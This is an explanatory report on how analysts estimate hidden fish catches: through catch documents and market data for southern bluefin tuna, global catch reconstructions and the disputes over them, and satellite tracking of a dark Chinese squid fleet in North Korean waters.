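CCSBT members have confirmed that the scheme will become electronic on 1 April 2027, a change that ICCAT has already made for Atlantic bluefin. Software can reject an impossible weight or a missing tag number, but it cannot detect a false weight that is plausible.

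### Watching the relation between two records

Clarke advised CCSBT to drop the market formula and outlined an alternative, the *correspondence approach*, which Japan had first proposed in 2019. Analysts leave two records as they are and check whether the relation between them changes, rather than adjusting one so that it should match the other.

Catch documents and Japanese customs data should match, because both record the weight of fish that each country sends to Japan. Clarke also compared the documents with auction tags to see what share of Japan's frozen wild southern bluefin was imported. Both sources showed that about half was imported in the early 2010s and about a quarter by 2020. Because they agreed so closely, she suggested that CCSBT could rely on the documents for this figure.

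Other pairs of figures are not expected to match but may still have a stable ratio. Tokyo's main fish market, Toyosu, and the market at Yaizu sell only part of the southern bluefin that enters Japan. If their sales are usually about 40% of the documented total and that share suddenly rises, some fish may be reaching the markets without documents.

| Year | Entered Japan, from catch documents (t) | Sold at Toyosu and Yaizu (t) | Ratio |
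|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15,998 | 5,712 | 36% |
| 2021 | 15,987 | 6,520 | 41% |
| 2022 | 14,822 | 6,124 | 41% |
| 2023 | 16,153 | 6,386 | 40% |
| 2024 | 14,681 | 6,417 | 44% |

In 2024 documented supply fell by 9% and sales rose slightly. If the ratio of sales to documented supply had stayed at its 2023 level, the two markets would have sold about 610 tonnes less. Undocumented fish could explain the difference, but so could traders selling tuna they had stored in 2023 or sending more of their fish to auction. CCSBT can use the ratio to decide where to investigate, but the ratio alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

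The approach also misses any concealment that was already present when the series began, because it detects only new concealment. If a fifth of the fish at market had been undocumented every year, the ratio would have been too high every year and would never have changed. The market formula, though flawed, was meant to estimate the total.

These comparisons can affect catch limits. Since 2021, CCSBT's members have been able to consider data from the sashimi market and Australia's tuna farms before setting the total allowable catch, according to Mongabay. Pew wants them to adopt the scientific recommendation automatically.

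### The 2025 comparison

The CCSBT secretariat's 2025 analysis compared documents with Japanese customs data for 2024. The figures for fresh and frozen Australian fish looked alarming when taken separately:

| Australian southern bluefin sent to Japan, 2024 | Catch documents (t) | Japanese customs (t) | Documents minus customs (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 5,418 | 703 | +4,715 |
| Frozen | 1,346 | 5,191 | −3,844 |
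| **Total** | **6,765** | **5,894** | **+871** |

Most of this discrepancy is clerical. The same pattern appears in every year since 2010, and the secretariat concluded that people filling in the Australian forms record large amounts of frozen fish as fresh. The error disappears when the two categories are added together, so the secretariat proposed comparing only the totals. Japanese customs made a similar mistake in 2018, when it recorded all the frozen tuna from Korea and Taiwan as fresh.

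The remaining 871 tonnes, or 12.9% of the documented weight, are harder to explain. In earlier years the two Australian totals never differed by more than about 4%. The documents list more fish than customs recorded, which is evidence against hidden catches, because a company hiding its catch would not document fish that never arrived. An Australian trade database also supports the documents. It shows 6,108 tonnes leaving South Australia, where the farms are, close to the 6,090 tonnes of farmed tuna that the documents show going from Australia to Japan in 2024.

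The discrepancy therefore probably arose after the fish left Australia. Some may have been at sea at the end of the year, in which case Japanese customs records should show a surplus of similar size in 2025. Customs officers may also have recorded some as another species. The secretariat did not say which explanation was correct.

The Korean gap is smaller, but its direction is more worrying. Korea's documents show 945 tonnes going to Japan, and Japanese customs recorded 1,122, which is 177 tonnes (18.7%) more. Late arrivals could explain one such year. From 2010 to 2021, the differences almost cancelled out, and the customs total was only 26 tonnes below the documented one. But customs recorded more than the documents in 2022, 2023 and 2024, by 573 tonnes altogether, and shipping delays should not cause an excess year after year.

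This does not show that Korea exceeded its limit. Converted to whole weight at a factor of 1.15, the customs figure for 2024 is about 1,290 tonnes, less than the 1,514 tonnes Korea reported catching. The extra fish could be part of the reported catch that went to Japan without a correct export record. Checking this would require comparing individual shipments, which the published totals do not allow.

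The secretariat also updated its comparison of individual fish weights. By mid-2025 it had matched 109,638 tuna seen in Japanese markets with their tagging forms. About 80% of the weights agreed to within 5%, the margin that Japan, Korea and Taiwan allow between weighing on board and at landing. Around 3,800 fish were at least 20% heavier at market than on the form, and 2,900 were at least 20% lighter. The secretariat considered these numbers close enough to attribute the differences to recording errors, since deliberate underreporting should make many more fish heavier at market than lighter. That is reasonable, although the heavier group is nearly a third larger. Korea again stands out, with about 15% of its fish outside the 20% margin, compared with 4% of Japan's.

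The sample is also small and uneven. In 2024 the secretariat could match only about 1% of all tagged fish, and only 0.05% of Australia's. Japan had stopped its survey at Yaizu, leaving Toyosu as the only market where surveyors read tags. Japan's share of the world's documented southern bluefin also fell from 87% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, so its markets now reveal less about the whole trade.

The secretariat's draft summary found "no significant discrepancy" in the distribution of southern bluefin in Japan in 2024, after accounting for delays between catch and import. It gave no threshold for what counts as significant. The conclusion is fair for the trade as a whole but less convincing for Korea.

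### Fish that leave no paper trail

A more basic limit is that the weight comparison covers only fish with a readable tag and a form that the secretariat could find. Surveyors examined 134,170 tuna between 2010 and mid-2025, but about 24,500 of them could not be compared. Most of those had damaged, hidden or missing tags. Another 3,128 had readable numbers that matched no form, probably because someone had miscopied a digit. Any undocumented fish in the survey would be in these groups. The problem has shrunk as tags have improved, and surveyors could read nearly all of them in 2024.

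Customs records also miss fish that people eat in the country that caught them. For example, sales of Pacific bluefin from Oma, a port in northern Japan famous for its tuna, led investigators to unreported catches. Police arrested the heads of two local seafood companies in February 2023, and prosecutions followed. Japan's parliament changed the law in June 2024. Fishers now have to report the number of large Pacific bluefin they catch as well as the weight, and traders have to keep records of individual fish. A count is harder to falsify than a weight because an inspector can compare it directly with the fish in a cold store.

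Catch documents also miss fish that are never reported in the first place. In 2005, according to WWF, a joint venture in Libyan waters moved 1,750 tonnes of live bluefin into cages, then killed and processed them at sea without reporting any catch to ICCAT. Trade data has an advantage in such cases because the products could still appear in an importing country's statistics, even if the first person in the chain reported nothing.

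Farms can hide smaller amounts more easily. Suppose a farm declares 1,000 tonnes of live tuna, secretly adds another 80, and all the fish gain 20% in weight. It will harvest 1,296 tonnes, so its papers will show apparent growth of just under 30%. Gagern and colleagues treated growth of 15% to 30% as plausible for most Mediterranean farms, so an inspector using the same range would have no reason to question the harvest.

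## Catch reconstructions: estimating what national statistics leave out

Auction and customs records miss the fish that families catch to eat and the unwanted fish that trawler crews throw back dead. To account for such fish, researchers make a *catch reconstruction*, which adds best estimates of missing fisheries to the official statistics. In *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, Pauly and Zeller (2016) combined 247 reconstructions of coastal waters with tuna catches from the high seas to estimate the world total for 1950 to 2010. They lead the Sea Around Us, a research project at the University of British Columbia.

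Analysts can check vessels' declared catches against auction totals, but nobody keeps a second record of a country's whole catch. To reconstruct it, they have to estimate each missing fishery's catch separately, using whatever evidence they can find, so the result depends heavily on their assumptions.

### From official landings to total catch

Pauly and Zeller argue that a blank in a database tends to become a zero when someone adds up the column, and zero is a bad estimate for a fishery that is known to exist. Fishing also leaves traces in the society around it, such as the seafood people eat and the fuel their boats burn, which allow at least a rough estimate. Their method has seven steps:

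1. Analysts start with the official series, usually the landings a country has reported to FAO. Landings are fish that crews keep and bring ashore, so the series leaves out discards.
2. They list what is missing. They check for industrial, artisanal, subsistence and recreational fishing, where *artisanal* means small-scale fishing for sale. They also look for gaps in the species list. If women gather cockles in an estuary and the statistics contain no cockles, the government has probably overlooked that fishery.
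3. They search for other evidence in local studies, nutrition surveys, colonial archives and interviews with experts.
4. They turn this evidence into *anchor points*, each an estimate of one sector's catch in one year. An anchor point often covers only part of the coast, so analysts scale it up by population, number of fishers or fishing area. They are meant to do so cautiously, because researchers may have studied an unusually good fishing ground.
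5. They fill in the years between anchor points. For commercial fishing they usually draw a straight line. For subsistence and recreational fishing they estimate a catch per person and multiply it by the population.
6. They add the missing catches to the official series and correct any official figures they think are too high.
7. They score the quality of the data for each sector and period from 1 to 4. The scores correspond to error ranges of 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% either way. There is no middle score, so analysts have to decide whether the data are good or poor.

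Suppose a country reported 60,000 tonnes of landings in 2000, of which trawlers caught 40,000. Household surveys in one district found that coastal people each ate 12 kilograms of fish they had caught themselves in 1990, and 8 kilograms in 2010. The midpoint, 10 kilograms, gives an estimate of 12,000 tonnes for the country's 1.2 million coastal people in 2000. The district has better fishing than most of the coast, so the analyst lowers the estimate by a quarter, to 9,000 tonnes.

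Canoe crews also sell fish on beaches where no official weighs it. Researchers counted 2,000 of these canoes in 1990 and 3,000 in 2010, each landing about 4 tonnes a year. That makes 8,000 tonnes in 1990 and 12,000 in 2010, and a straight line between them gives 10,000 for 2000. Observers found that trawlers discard 0.3 tonnes for every tonne they land, which adds 12,000 tonnes. Patrol reports suggest that ten unlicensed foreign trawlers take 800 tonnes each, and anglers catch another 1,000 tonnes, according to a survey.

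| Fishery | Catch in 2000 (t) | Score | Error range (± t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported landings | 60,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| Discards by trawlers | 12,000 | 2 | 3,600 |
| Canoes selling on beaches | 10,000 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Subsistence | 9,000 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Unlicensed foreign trawlers | 8,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Anglers | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | **27,600** |

The reconstructed catch is two-thirds above the official figure, but only a fifth of the gap, the foreign trawlers' 8,000 tonnes, clearly involves lawbreaking. The families, anglers and canoe crews may never have been required to report their catch.

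If all the errors go in the same direction, the total ranges from about 72,000 to 128,000 tonnes. But the scores are the analyst's opinion of the data and don't allow for every mistake. If trawlers discarded 0.15 tonnes per tonne landed, discards would be 6,000 tonnes, well below their estimated range.

### The world total

FAO's figures show the marine catch peaking at 86 million tonnes in 1996 and falling slowly to about 77 million by 2010. Pauly and Zeller put the 1996 peak at 130 million. For the whole period from 1950, their estimates are 53% higher than the official total.

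The reconstructed catch also fell faster after its 1996 peak, by 1.22 million tonnes a year compared with 0.38 million in the official figures. Part of the difference comes from its higher starting level. As a share of the 1996 catch, the decline is about 0.9% a year in the reconstruction and about 0.4% in the official figures.

The official decline looks gentler partly because governments have gradually started to count small-scale fishing without correcting earlier years. Suppose a country's industrial catch falls from 100 tonnes to 80 while its small boats catch a steady 20. If officials count the small boats only in the later year, the reported total stays at 100 even though the true total has fallen from 120 to 100.

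Pauly and Zeller's estimates by sector give a rough idea of what was missing in 2010. The table combines their 2010 figures for commercial fishing with recent yearly averages for the other sectors.

| Part of the reconstructed catch | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Industrial landings | 73 |
| Artisanal landings | 22 |
| Discards | 10.3 |
| Subsistence | 3.8 |
| Recreational | just under 1 |
| **Total** | **about 110** |
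| Reported to FAO | about 77 |
| **Gap** | **about 33** |

Discards make up nearly a third of the gap, but they don't show that governments misreported their landings, because FAO's world catch database excludes discards by design. Subsistence and recreational fishing account for up to another 5 million tonnes. Countries can include recreational catches when they respond to FAO's annual request for data, but most recreational catches are still missing from the statistics, and governments rarely report subsistence catches.

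That leaves at least 18 million tonnes of industrial and artisanal landings. Companies hid some of this fish, and small boats landed some that no official weighed. Pauly and Zeller classified catches as reported or unreported, not as legal or illegal, so their world total does not show how much of the 18 million tonnes was concealed.

### What other fisheries scientists objected to

Few critics doubted that the official figures were too low. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Do “Catch Reconstructions” really Implicate Overfishing?* collects responses from five scientists, several of whom said this was already well known. They objected mainly to the quality of individual estimates and to what Pauly and Zeller inferred from the decline in catches.

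Martin Pastoors, chief scientist of a trawler owners' association, examined the Dutch reconstruction. Its analysts had treated "unallocated" catches, a category in international stock assessments, as unreported fish. Pastoors said these amounts often came from different ways of converting dead weight to live weight. The analysts divided them among countries in proportion to reported catches, then extrapolated them back over most of the period from 1950 to 1990, when no such figures existed. If Pastoors is right, they counted a modest accounting difference as decades of unreported catch. He works for the industry, but others can check his objection against the original reports.

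David Agnew, then at the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, thought the reconstruction's broad conclusions were probably correct. But he could not trace about 100,000 tonnes of supposedly unreported catch in the Atlantic part of the Antarctic. Only the krill fishery was large enough to explain it, and he found no evidence in the supporting documents that vessels had misreported krill on that scale.

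Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington noted that scientists can spend months reconstructing the catch of a single American stock and still not trust the result. He doubted that a consultant could cover every fishery in a country in a similar time. Pauly and Zeller's project was larger than this suggests, with 103 lead authors and 279 other contributors. The reconstructions they checked cited an average of about 35 publications each, which is still not many for six decades of fishing in several sectors.

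Hilborn's other objection was that catches are a poor guide to the number of fish left in the sea. Catches had not fallen in the Mediterranean, where many stocks were heavily overfished, but had fallen in the Northeast Pacific, where stocks were abundant. Catches can also fall because a government has cut quotas to let a stock recover. Pauly and Zeller had tried to allow for this by excluding the United States, northwestern Europe, Australia and New Zealand, where quotas are common. They still found a decline of 1.01 million tonnes a year in the rest of the world.

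Karl-Michael Werner of the University of Bergen pointed out that this test still included Peru, which also sets quotas for its large anchoveta fishery. Using other figures from the Sea Around Us, he calculated that anchoveta and Alaska pollock accounted for 10 million tonnes of the decline between 1996 and 2010. Discards fell by another 5 million tonnes, which is an improvement if crews are wasting fewer fish. Catches of all other species together fell by 6 million tonnes, so most of the decline does not necessarily mean that fish were running out worldwide.

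Werner also suspected that Pauly and Zeller had chosen 1996 and 2010 because one was a high point and the other a low point. This criticism is less convincing, because they fitted a regression to all the years and found that the trend changed in 1996. But their data ended in 2010, and a low catch that year would still make the slope somewhat steeper.

### The dispute with FAO

FAO acknowledges that its figures leave out some catch, but its staff defended them in an exchange of papers in 2017. Pauly and Zeller (2017) replied to Ye and colleagues at FAO in *The best catch data that can possibly be?*, a title they used to sum up the FAO staff's position. Pauly and Zeller stressed that FAO's work was important and said they were not trying to replace its database. But they wanted FAO to treat its catch figures as estimates that others could prove wrong, and to encourage governments to correct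 their figures for past years when they start counting a new fishery.

Official catch figures, like reconstructions, are uncertain. Most governments estimate their national catch by scaling up from samples, yet they publish a single figure without an error range. Some official series barely change after events that should have affected the catch. The figures for western Indonesia, for example, hardly changed when the country banned trawling there in 1980.

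But weaknesses in the official figures don't make a reconstruction right. Pauly and Zeller compared their work to research on forests, where government reports to FAO suggested that annual forest loss had nearly halved, while satellite images and careful sampling showed that it had doubled. Nobody can measure past subsistence catches directly, as satellites can measure forest cover, so researchers can rarely test a reconstruction against an independent total.

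In a similar dispute over Senegal, Belhabib, Koutob and colleagues defended their reconstruction of the country's catches against Chaboud and other scientists in *Counting pirogues and missing the boat*. They conceded that analysts often have to make broad assumptions to reconcile conflicting data. They thought reconstructions could help governments set the general direction of fisheries policy, rather than make year-to-year decisions. That limit is sensible, since an annual quota needs more precision than a line drawn between two old surveys can give.

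Reconstructions have led some governments to collect better data. According to Pauly and Zeller, Mauritania and Guinea-Bissau decided to start counting recreational catches largely because reconstructions had shown that these catches were missing.

### China's catch: too high at home, too low abroad

A reconstruction can also lower an official figure. The best-documented case is China, where researchers have concluded that officials overstated the catch in home waters and understated the catch of vessels fishing far away.

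Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, used a statistical model to check China's reported home catch. They divided the ocean into small cells and predicted how much fish each should yield from its depth, plant growth and other conditions. The model worked well in most of the world, but China's reported catches were far above its predictions. For 1999, China reported about 10 million tonnes, while the model predicted about 5.5 million. Watson and Pauly suggested that local officials had inflated the figures because their superiors rewarded them for raising production.

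The model could show that China's reported catch was unusual, but not that it was false. *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China* (Szuwalski, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) offered another explanation. Intense fishing had removed many large predators from the East China Sea, which could have let the smaller fish they ate multiply. An ecosystem model that included this effect produced catches close to the reported ones.

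After an agricultural census, China lowered its reported wild catch for 2006 by more than 2 million tonnes. This supports Watson and Pauly's finding that China's reported catches were too high, though the correction was much smaller than the gap they had estimated for 1999.

Pauly and other researchers (2014) estimated China's catch abroad in *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century*. They searched news stories, official documents and other sources for reports of Chinese vessels in each country's waters, then multiplied the estimated number of vessels by a typical annual catch for each type. Random draws from the range of possible values gave an average of 4.6 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2011, with a likely range of 3.4 to 6.1 million. China had reported an average of 368,000 tonnes a year to FAO.

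Even the lowest estimate is about nine times the reported catch, so modest errors could not explain the gap. Larger errors are possible, because about two-thirds of the estimated catch came from African waters, where vessel counts were often uncertain. If the researchers assumed too high a catch per vessel, the total would be too high by the same proportion. Some Chinese-owned vessels fly the flag of the country where they fish, so their catch belongs in that country's statistics, not China's.

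If both studies are right, the errors they found in China's reported catch nearly cancel out. China would have overstated its home catch by about 4.6 million tonnes in 1999 and understated its catch abroad by about 4.2 million tonnes a year in the following decade. Someone who checked only the national total might conclude that China's figures were accurate, although both parts were badly wrong. Pauly and Zeller adjusted for both errors in their world total.

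China's figures also affect the global trend. In *Comments on FAO’s State of Fisheries and Aquaculture, or ‘SOFIA 2010’*, Pauly and Froese argued that analysts should exclude China's reported catches when assessing whether the world catch is stable. FAO has questioned other countries' figures, and called Myanmar's reported growth of 121% in a decade "astonishing".

### How much fishing is illegal or unreported

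Reconstructions combine unreported landings with discards and fish caught for family meals, so they don't give a separate figure for illegal fishing. Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009) tried to produce one in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*. They estimated illegal and unreported catches in 292 fisheries, covering up to four of the main species in each country or high-seas area, and left out discards and unregulated artisanal catches. Their evidence included patrol records, trade data, stock assessments and expert opinion.

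For each fishery they set a lower and an upper limit. Added together, the lower limits came to 5.1 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2003 and the upper limits to 12.0 million. These fisheries supplied 46% of the world's reported marine catch, so Agnew and colleagues scaled the results up:

**5.1 ÷ 0.46 = 11 million tonnes, and 12.0 ÷ 0.46 = 26 million tonnes**

More than half of the final estimate therefore comes from fisheries outside the study, on the assumption that they had the same rate of illegal fishing as those in it. That may not be true, because the rates found ranged from 3% of the reported catch in the Northeast Pacific to 37% in the Eastern Central Atlantic, off West Africa. Illegal fishing was more common where governance was weaker, while fish prices and the size of a country's waters made no significant difference.

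The largest regional amount was in the Northwest Pacific, at 1.3 to 3.5 million tonnes. Agnew and colleagues attributed nearly all of the increase there to China and Russia, but they were less confident in this estimate than in the others.

The roughly 18 million tonnes of missing commercial landings in the 2010 reconstruction fall within Agnew and colleagues' range of 11 to 26 million, but this agreement is weak support for either estimate. The reconstruction includes unregulated artisanal catches that Agnew and colleagues excluded, and the two estimates cover different years. They also aren't fully independent, because Agnew and colleagues took their catch data for each country's waters from the Sea Around Us.

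### Why the studies do not add up

FAO considered commissioning a new global estimate, but first asked the consultants Macfadyen, Caillart and Agnew to examine the existing research. They compared 44 studies in *Review of studies estimating IUU fishing and the methodologies utilized* (2016) and concluded that nobody could combine the local and regional results into a reliable world total.

Some of the studies covered the same fish, so adding their estimates together would count some catch more than once. A vessel's unreported catch could appear in one estimate for the country whose flag it flew, another for the country whose waters it fished in and a third for the regional tuna commission. Other fisheries were missing altogether. Seven of the 44 studies dealt with the Antarctic, which supplies less than 0.5% of the world's catch, but only two covered rivers and lakes, which supply about an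 eighth.

The studies also measured different things. Several reconstructions described the whole gap between estimated and official catches as illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, although it included discards and family catches that broke no rule. Macfadyen and colleagues therefore advised against using reconstructions to estimate illegal fishing, but thought the method was probably the best available for estimating how much fish people remove from the sea.

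They advised against a new global estimate because its error range would be so wide that comparing two such estimates, made some years apart, could not show whether illegal fishing had fallen. They preferred local or regional studies that researchers could repeat with the same method. In 2023 Macfadyen described the review as somewhat outdated but still drew on its findings.

### Two estimates for Pacific tuna

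The tuna fisheries of the Pacific islands are a good test of that advice, because the same consultancy has estimated IUU fishing there twice. MRAG Asia Pacific's *Towards the Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (2016) used data from 2010 to 2015. According to SPC, a scientific and development organisation for the Pacific, it estimated the IUU catch at 306,440 tonnes a year, worth $616 million. The second estimate, for 2017 to 2019, was 192,186 tonnes, worth $333 million.

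Souter, Lowe and colleagues (2021) produced the newer figure in *The Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing in the Pacific*. They divided IUU fishing into risks such as unlicensed fishing, misreporting and illegal transfers between ships, and set a best estimate, a minimum and a maximum for each. They combined these estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique Clarke used to test the market formula. The simulation made values near the best estimate more likely when the evidence was reasonable, and treated every value in the range as equally likely when it was very uncertain.

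The estimate fell by 37%, but illegal fishing may not have fallen by as much. RNZ's *Illegal fishing in Pacific much lower than 2016 level, says report* attributes the biggest changes to better information. The first study deliberately used broad ranges because its data were so uncertain. For the second, Souter and colleagues could compare logbooks with observers' records for 1,930 purse-seine trips, and with the fish unloaded in port for more than 6,000 longline trips.

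Most of the 192,186 tonnes involved licensed vessels, not the unlicensed "pirate" boats popularly associated with illegal fishing. Toito'ona (2022), in *Pacific-licensed vessels top IUU fishing list in the region by misreporting catch*, reports that misreporting was the main problem and that purse seiners accounted for 89% of the volume.

The 192,186 tonnes also include fish that crews overreported or recorded as the wrong species, because Souter and colleagues counted all fish affected by a violation. If a crew logs 10 tonnes of bigeye as yellowfin, those 10 tonnes count as IUU fishing even though the logbook gives the correct total weight. Adding the figure to the reported tuna catch would therefore overstate how much tuna the vessels caught.

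## Satellite tracking of fishing fleets

Auction records and catch reconstructions start with fish that were sold, shipped or eaten, while satellites record the vessels, which lets researchers study waters where nobody inspects the catch. To estimate a catch from satellite data, researchers have to establish that vessels were present, that they were fishing, and how much each was likely to catch in a day. Satellites provide strong evidence of presence and reasonable evidence of fishing, but researchers have to get the catch rate from another source.

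### What each sensor detects

Ships carry AIS transponders to avoid collisions. The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed, and receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signal. CSIS's *Cracking Down on Illegal Chinese Fishing in North Korean Waters* notes that international rules require AIS on vessels that travel internationally and exceed 300 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. Many fishing vessels are smaller than that.

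A *dark vessel* is one that does not appear in public tracking data. Its crew may have switched off the AIS transponder, but the vessel may also never have had one, or may be fishing where satellites receive AIS signals poorly.

Many governments also require fishing vessels to carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports positions to the authorities but not to other ships. Crews cannot legally switch it off. Governments often restrict access to the data, so a government can track one of its vessels even when the public cannot.

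*A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* calls AIS and VMS cooperative systems because the vessel reports its own position. Radar and cameras can detect a vessel even if its crew doesn't cooperate.

| Source | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity and movements of vessels that broadcast | Vessels with no working transponder, or in areas of poor reception |
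| VMS | Identity and movements, for the authorities | Vessels that no government requires to carry it |
| Satellite radar | Large metal vessels, by day or night and through cloud | Most vessels under 15 metres, and the identity of all of them |
| Night-light imaging | Vessels that fish with bright lamps | Vessels without lamps, and those under cloud |
| High-resolution optical images | Type of vessel, and sometimes its gear | Vessels under cloud, in darkness or outside the small area of each image |

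### Matching radar images to AIS

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest search for dark vessels so far. The search used radar images of coastal waters taken from 2017 to 2021 by the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites, which together passed over most coasts about every six days.

A metal hull reflects radar much more strongly than the sea around it. The software therefore marked a pixel as a possible vessel if

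**brightness > μ + nσ**

where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding water, σ is its standard deviation, and n was between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network trained on examples that experts had checked then removed false detections and estimated each object's length. These estimates are rough. A pixel covers about 20 metres, and the typical error in length was about one pixel.

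The next step was to work out which of the detected vessels were broadcasting. A ship seldom sends an AIS message at the exact moment of the image, so the researchers used its positions before and after to calculate where it could have been. They scored each possible pairing of a broadcasting ship with a radar detection:

**score = p × L(detect) × L(match)**

Here p is the probability that the ship was at that spot, L(detect) is the chance that radar would have picked it up, and L(match) measures how well its known length agrees with the length in the image. If a 30-metre trawler and a 200-metre tanker were both close to a small detection, L(match) would be much higher for the trawler. The software accepted the best pairing, removed that ship and detection from the list, and repeated the process. Any detection left without an acceptable match counted as dark.

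The result depends on the threshold, the lowest match score that the software accepts. If it is too high, ships that were broadcasting look dark, and if it is too low, the software pairs dark vessels with signals from other ships. Paolo and colleagues calculated that about 17 million ships with AIS should have been visible across all the images, and chose the threshold that produced that many matches. This makes the total plausible, but some individual matches will still be wrong.

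Some crews falsify the location they broadcast, which causes a different error. In one place, radar detects a vessel that appears not to be broadcasting, while AIS shows a ship somewhere else. The mismatch is a useful warning, but the software cannot link the two records to the same ship.

### Telling fishing from sailing

A series of AIS positions often shows what a vessel is doing. A trawler slows down to tow its net and may go back and forth over the same ground, while a longliner spends hours setting its line and then returns along it. Vessels travelling to port usually move faster and in straighter lines. A neural network can learn these patterns from labelled tracks and then classify each new position as fishing or not fishing, but the track does not show how much the vessel caught.

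A radar image shows a vessel at a single moment, so there is no track to classify. Paolo and colleagues gave a neural network the vessel's estimated length and 11 maps of its surroundings, including depth, water temperature, distance from port and other traffic. The network correctly distinguished fishing vessels from other ships in 90.5% of test cases. This doesn't show whether a vessel was fishing at the time, because a trawler heading home also counts as a fishing vessel.

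The researchers also chose test vessels that broadcast AIS, because they needed to know the vessels' identities. Paolo and colleagues warn that the model may misclassify more vessels in places such as Southeast Asia, where some areas have no public tracking.

### The dark fleet off North Korea

Reported catches of Pacific flying squid in South Korean and Japanese waters have fallen by about 80% since 2003. Jungsam Lee of the Korea Maritime Institute suspected that the decline was partly caused by a large Chinese fleet that travelled to North Korean waters each season. In 2018 he took the problem to Jaeyoon Park of Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing by satellite. With colleagues from four countries, they published the results in *Science Advances* in July 2020 as *Illuminating Dark Fishing Fleets in North Korea*.

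*No longer a secret* (Park, 2021) describes how the team combined four data sources. They started with pair trawlers, which are easy to recognise from above because they work in twos with a net between them. A neural network found the pairs in high-resolution optical images, and the team checked their number and location against radar. They then used night-light images to find vessels that attract squid with lamps. Finally, they used AIS from the minority of vessels that broadcast to learn which ports the fleet came from.

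The lamps also helped to separate Chinese vessels from North Korean ones. Hanich and Seto, two of the study's authors, report that the Chinese vessels carried as many as 700 bulbs, while the wooden North Korean boats had between 5 and 20. They give these counts for the Chinese fleet:

| Vessels of Chinese origin | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair trawlers | 796 | 588 |
| Lighting vessels | 108 | 130 |
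| **Total** | **904** | **718** |

The counts are the strongest part of the study because different sensors produced similar results. They are more likely to be too low than too high because clouds and gaps in satellite coverage hid some vessels. The South Korean coast guard also counted hundreds of vessels passing through its waters on their way north.

Some physical evidence also supports the night-light method. It detected about 3,000 North Korean boats in Russian waters in 2018, apparently pushed there by competition from the trawlers. The number of empty or wrecked North Korean boats that washed ashore in Japan rose and fell with these detections. In 2020, estimated fishing time in Russian waters dropped by nearly 95%, and almost no wrecks washed ashore.

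### How the researchers established where the vessels came from

Only a fraction of the fleet broadcast AIS, but those vessels had sailed from Chinese ports and fished in Chinese waters. Urbina's *The Deadly Secret of China's Invisible Armada* lists further evidence, including South Korean inspection records, typically Chinese gear and hull designs, and earlier fishing in Chinese waters that are closed to foreigners. Urbina's reporting team also saw about two dozen fishing vessels heading for North Korean waters, all flying Chinese flags.

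This is good evidence that the fleet as a whole came from China, but it does not identify each vessel's owner or show whether the Chinese government had authorised the trips. Global Fishing Watch's *Report Exposes Rampant Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters* assumes Chinese ownership but says many were probably "three-no boats", which have no registration, flag or licence. A vessel can fly a Chinese flag without being registered in China, so Urbina's observation does not establish whether these vessels were registered there.

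### From vessel-days to tonnes of squid

Park and colleagues estimated that the fleet caught more than 160,000 tonnes of squid in 2017 and 2018, worth over $440 million. That was roughly as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. Dunn (2020), in *How researchers are tracking illegal ghost boats*, reports a catch of 101,300 tonnes worth $275 million for 2017, and a catch worth $171 million for 2018. Subtracting the 2017 tonnage from the two-year total leaves about 60,000 tonnes for 2018.

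The basic calculation is:

**catch = number of vessels × days fished per vessel × catch per vessel per day**

Satellites helped estimate the first two quantities. The third is a form of catch per unit effort, and the team had no such figures from the Chinese fleet. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Experts from four countries joined forces to find out the real cause*, the team based its estimate on smaller South Korean vessels fishing nearby.

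A follow-up study suggests how much depends on this assumption. For 2019, Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020) reported at least 790 vessels, about 82,000 vessel-days and a catch worth $240 million. That is about $2,900 a day for each vessel, or roughly one tonne of squid at the prices implied by the estimates for 2017 and 2020. The conversion is approximate, partly because the vessel-days came from coast guard counts and the catch from satellite detections.

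At one tonne a day, 82,000 vessel-days would produce 82,000 tonnes of squid. The catch would be about 57,000 tonnes if the true rate were 0.7 tonnes a day, and 123,000 tonnes if it were 1.5. A 10% error in the number of vessels would change the result by only about 8,000 tonnes.

Global Fishing Watch calls the original estimate conservative because the Chinese vessels were larger than the South Korean ones. This is plausible, since larger vessels can usually tow bigger nets. But the catch rate could be too high if the South Korean boats fished in better areas, or if the Chinese vessels spent more time searching, sheltering or catching other species. The 160,000 tonnes is therefore a reasonable central estimate but not a minimum.

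The estimates also show that the number of vessels is a poor measure of how much they catch. Between 2017 and 2018 the number of vessels fell by about a fifth, but the estimated catch fell by about 40%. A severe heat wave reduced squid catches in 2018, so vessels probably caught less per day at sea.

The team had no reported catch for this fleet to compare with its estimate. The whole amount is likely unreported, unless China's reported distant-water catch includes some of it. The study does not establish how much of the squid's decline the fleet caused, because warming water may have affected where the squid spawn and migrate.

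### Why the study called the fishing a likely breach of sanctions

In 2017 the United Nations Security Council barred North Korea from selling fishing rights. Hanich and Seto explain that the Chinese vessels' fishing violated these sanctions if China or North Korea had authorised it, and broke Chinese or North Korean law if neither had.

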